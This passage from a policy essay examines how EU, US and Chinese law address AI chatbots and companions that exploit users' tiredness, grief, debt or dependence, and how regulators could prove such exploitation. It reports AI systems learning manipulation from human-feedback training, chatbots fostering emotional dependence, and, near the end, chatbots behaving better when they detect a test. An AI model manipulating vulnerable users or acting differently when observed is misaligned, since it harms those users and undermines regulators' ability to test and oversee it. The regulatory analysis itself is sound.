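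By then, Character.AI had banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots. The ban requires the company to know a user's age but not to judge who is vulnerable. It cuts off teenagers who were using the service without trouble, and it does nothing for lonely adults.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, agreed in December to buy the platform for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale would include adult users' chat histories. The state attorneys general who opposed the plan said the assets for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged.

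Such scores may have helped the company protect people, but a new owner could use them to find the users who are easiest to keep talking. The attorneys general argue that the contract would not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Character.AI replies that it is selling a working service, not data to a data buyer, and that the sale will not include accounts of users under 18. A Delaware court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

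## Laws that protect people whose capacity is limited

Character.AI's risk scores could help a company protect its users or exploit them, so lawmakers have to address both. They can forbid companies to exploit people's limits, which doesn't require a company to know anything about its users. They can also require companies to notice when someone is struggling, which often means inferring things the person has not disclosed. European, American and Chinese laws combine these approaches to different degrees.

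### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulation, applies only if an AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must also materially distort someone's behaviour, or be meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Finally, the resulting decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

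The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* can help regulators interpret these conditions, but Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that they are not binding. Under the guidelines, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no person intended it to manipulate. This includes systems that learn to manipulate because training on human feedback rewarded it, as happened in simulations by Williams and colleagues. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions. A company might argue that filtering its training data was enough, although filters sometimes failed in those simulations.

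Regulators only have to show that the technique can change people's behaviour, not that it already has. They normally consider its effect on an average member of the group it targets. A chatbot that misled only 2% of its users might look harmless by that standard, so the Commission lets regulators consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits people's weaknesses to get them to exercise without rest or water until one of them has a heart attack. Another is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour.

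Maya's lost Saturday would hardly count as significant harm. The Commission considers how many people a system harms, but it also expects the effect on each person to be significant, so an assistant that made a million workers lose one Saturday each might not break the ban. Late requests that wore Maya out for months would be a stronger case, because short-term effects can become significant if they occur often.

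The harm condition also permits some covert influence. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because users' discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts. Anyone who thinks it is disrespectful to act secretly on a person's weakness would object to that chatbot however well it worked.

### Why tiredness and grief are probably not on the list

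Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. But a regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that people in these groups already have less capacity to protect themselves.

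Most temporary states fall outside these categories. The Commission describes disability as long-term impairment and expects a social or economic situation to be fairly stable, although it accepts temporary unemployment and heavy debt. It excludes loneliness and "grievances" because anyone can experience them. It does not discuss ordinary tiredness or grief here, but the same reasoning would probably exclude both, including Maya's tiredness after a late shift. Someone with a chronic illness that causes exhaustion might qualify through disability, and a grieving 80-year-old widow might qualify if the system exploited a weakness caused by her age.

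A system that exploits tiredness or loneliness can still break Article 5(1)(a), but then the regulator must also prove the technique and the impaired decision. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, for example, Article 5(1)(b) might cover a customer deep in debt, but an anxious customer would probably need a long-term condition to qualify.

For either customer, accepting a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund may not count as significant harm. EU consumer law fits this case better because it doesn't require significant harm. A regulator only has to show that an unfair practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

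In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of vulnerable groups cannot work as the only trigger for protection. They describe a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Because this user belongs to several groups, a system could apply the strictest group's rule, which might restrict the user needlessly, or the first rule that matched, which would be arbitrary. People also move in and out of vulnerability, and a divorce or a lost job can make someone vulnerable who wasn't before.

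Xu and colleagues would still treat childhood as a reason for extra protection. An AI companion may shape what a child expects from relationships without the child writing anything that reveals it, so the child's age may be the only sign of the risk. A list of protected groups also lets a company know in advance whom the law protects.

### Chatbot laws in New York, California and China

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. China followed in April 2026 with rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction (Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The table compares the main duties these laws and rules impose.

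| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Everyone, at the start and at least every three hours | Anyone who might otherwise be misled; known minors at least every three hours | Everyone, with further reminders for minors |
| Reminders to take a break | None | Known minors, at least every three hours | Everyone, after two hours of continuous use |
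| What the company must detect | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Risks to users, including overdependence |

In both American states, companies must refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. Recognising what someone has written is easier than estimating a state they have not mentioned, and neither law requires companies to detect dependence or fatigue. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and from July 2027 companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

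China's rules go further. According to Just Security, Article 8 forbids companies from catering to users so much that the users become dependent or their real relationships suffer. It also forbids emotional manipulation that pushes people towards decisions against their own interests. This second ban appears broader than the EU's because it is not limited to significant harm. Article 10 requires warnings about overdependence. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other humanlike services.

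Article 13 requires companies to promptly identify security risks to users and take emergency measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Companies must also assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, Latham & Watkins writes.

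Few conversations last long enough to trigger the timed reminders, judging by OpenAI's figures for teenagers. Leo could talk to a companion for 90 minutes after midnight every night and never see a break reminder. It is also uncertain how much the reminders help people who see them.

### What companies must infer to protect people

A company can run a two-hour timer without knowing anything about the user. The same is true of providing a convenient way to leave the conversation, which Digital Policy Alert lists as another requirement in China. An inspector can check both by timing a session on an ordinary account and trying to leave it.

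Warnings about overdependence are different because the company has to decide who is overdependent. OpenAI's estimates suggest dependence is so rare that even a good detector would raise many false alarms. A company could instead warn everyone, but people would probably learn to ignore the warning.

Even rules based on age can require companies to collect more data. California's extra duties apply only to users whom a company knows to be minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out. China's rules partly address this problem, since Digital Policy Alert classes their Article 14 as an age-verification requirement, but adults may then have to prove their age too.

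Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), two Chinese legal scholars, argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that China's rules define vulnerable users too narrowly and propose adding mental state as a criterion. This could protect a lonely or depressed adult whom an age-based rule would miss. But a company would have to assess every user's mental state to find the few who need protection.

In the EU, such an assessment would probably produce health data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to process health data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent, and requires them to collect only the personal data they need. A person in crisis is poorly placed to give that consent, so a company would have to ask beforehand or rely on another ground.

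The AI Act also limits emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Article 5(1)(f) bans this at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

Suppose Nadia rates chatbot answers and her employer wants to know when her attention lapses. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work covers a camera that estimates how bored she is, but not one that estimates how tired she is, because the Act counts fatigue as a physical state. The ban also covers software that infers boredom from how she types, but not from what she writes. If she operated dangerous machinery, her employer could monitor her concentration for safety but could not use the data to judge her performance.

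Fatigue is hard to distinguish from boredom. According to one theory of mental fatigue described earlier, a tired person has lost the desire to go on, which is close to being bored. An employer could label a boredom detector a fatigue detector, so an inspector would need to know what the system measures.

The AI Act permits emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as high-risk, and companies must tell people when they use it. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Once those rules apply, they will cover an AI companion that infers sadness from a user's voice, but not one that infers it only from text, unless that companion is high-risk for another reason. Most chatbots rely on text, which may be just as revealing.

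Detecting distress can also increase a company's legal risk. When the Commission considers whether a system breaks the manipulation ban, it asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. As an example of harm a company could not have foreseen, it describes someone who becomes depressed because of events in their life that the company knew nothing about. A company that has already scored a user as depressed would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable than one that never checked. A duty to detect distress would remove this incentive not to check, but it would also reduce everyone's privacy.

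Xu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a chatbot responds to the situation in a conversation without diagnosing the user, and discards its assessment when the situation ends. If someone asks it to confirm that their neighbours are spying on them, for example, it can decline without deciding whether they are ill. The company would then have no list of vulnerable users to sell if it went bankrupt. However, dependence may become visible only over weeks, so a chatbot that kept no record would often miss it.

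Detecting that a person's capacity is limited also doesn't settle whom to tell. In a training exercise in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), a user tells a chatbot they are panicking and asks for privacy. Trainees have to decide whether the chatbot should alert a parent, teacher or doctor, and whether it should tell the user if it does.

### Changing the product for everyone

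This problem mostly doesn't arise in cases about addictive design, because they concern a product's features. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night.

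The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. In the two-selves model, these changes would lower p, the probability that a video hooks the impulsive self, for every user, so TikTok would not need to work out which users have trouble stopping. But people who enjoy infinite scroll and can stop when they like would lose it too.

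American courts have addressed the problem through lawsuits over harm to individuals. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded damages to a young woman who had used them compulsively since childhood. Damages compensate her but do not require the companies to change their platforms, though they may do so to avoid further claims.

The EU has not added a specific ban on addictive AI. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the AI Act's bans, concluded that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) already cover the most harmful cases. The Commission promised to monitor addictive design, AI companions and chatbots that offer therapy. Just over 10% of the 547 responses to its consultation had included requests for further bans of some kind.

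### Enforcement and proof

Companies that break the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to a national authority. But the enforcement rules did not apply until 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans took effect, and in May some countries had not yet designated an authority. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) found no reports of formal enforcement as of April. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

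A regulator would need several kinds of evidence to show that a system had exploited a limit. Suppose the regulator investigates Maya's assistant and obtains its log and her sleep tracker data. Maya is tired on 30% of evenings. If the assistant took no account of her tiredness, about 30 of every 100 late requests would fall on tired evenings, typically give or take about 5 by chance. If 50 of 100 fell on tired evenings, chance would be a poor explanation.

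This would not yet prove that the assistant was targeting her tiredness, because shifts may open up more often after busy days, which also tire Maya. The regulator could ask the company to hold a randomly chosen half of the late requests until breakfast. If Maya accepted more requests at night than at breakfast, and the gap appeared mainly on evenings when she was tired, tiredness would be the likely cause of the gap.

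At the rates assumed at the start, she accepts 80% of requests when tired and 60% when rested, so she would accept about 40 of the 50 requests made on tired evenings instead of 30. The regulator would still have to argue that ten extra shifts were a significant harm.

Only the company could run this experiment, and it also holds the log. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from large platforms, but the Centre for Future Generations calls the process slow and contested. It also says the law's independent auditors examine how a platform assessed its risks but do not measure the risks themselves. In court, platforms have pointed to inconclusive research while withholding data that could answer the question.

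Regulators have an easier task with chatbots because they can send matched messages and compare the replies, as Jiang and colleagues did. A chatbot might behave better when it detects a test, but the Commission lists this behavior as an example of a deceptive technique, and the AI Act may prohibit it if it is likely to cause significant harm.

A recent ban on a different harm shows how lawmakers could make proof simpler. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans systems made to generate intimate images of people without their consent, and it gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the amendment also bans systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. An inspector can test whether a system produces these images by typing requests, without having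 to find a victim or prove anyone's state of mind.

Lawmakers could write a similar rule for chatbots that use a customer's money worries to sell a worse deal, when inspectors can reproduce the behavior. A rule for dependence would be much harder to write, because dependence builds up over weeks and an inspector could not reproduce it in a single conversation.
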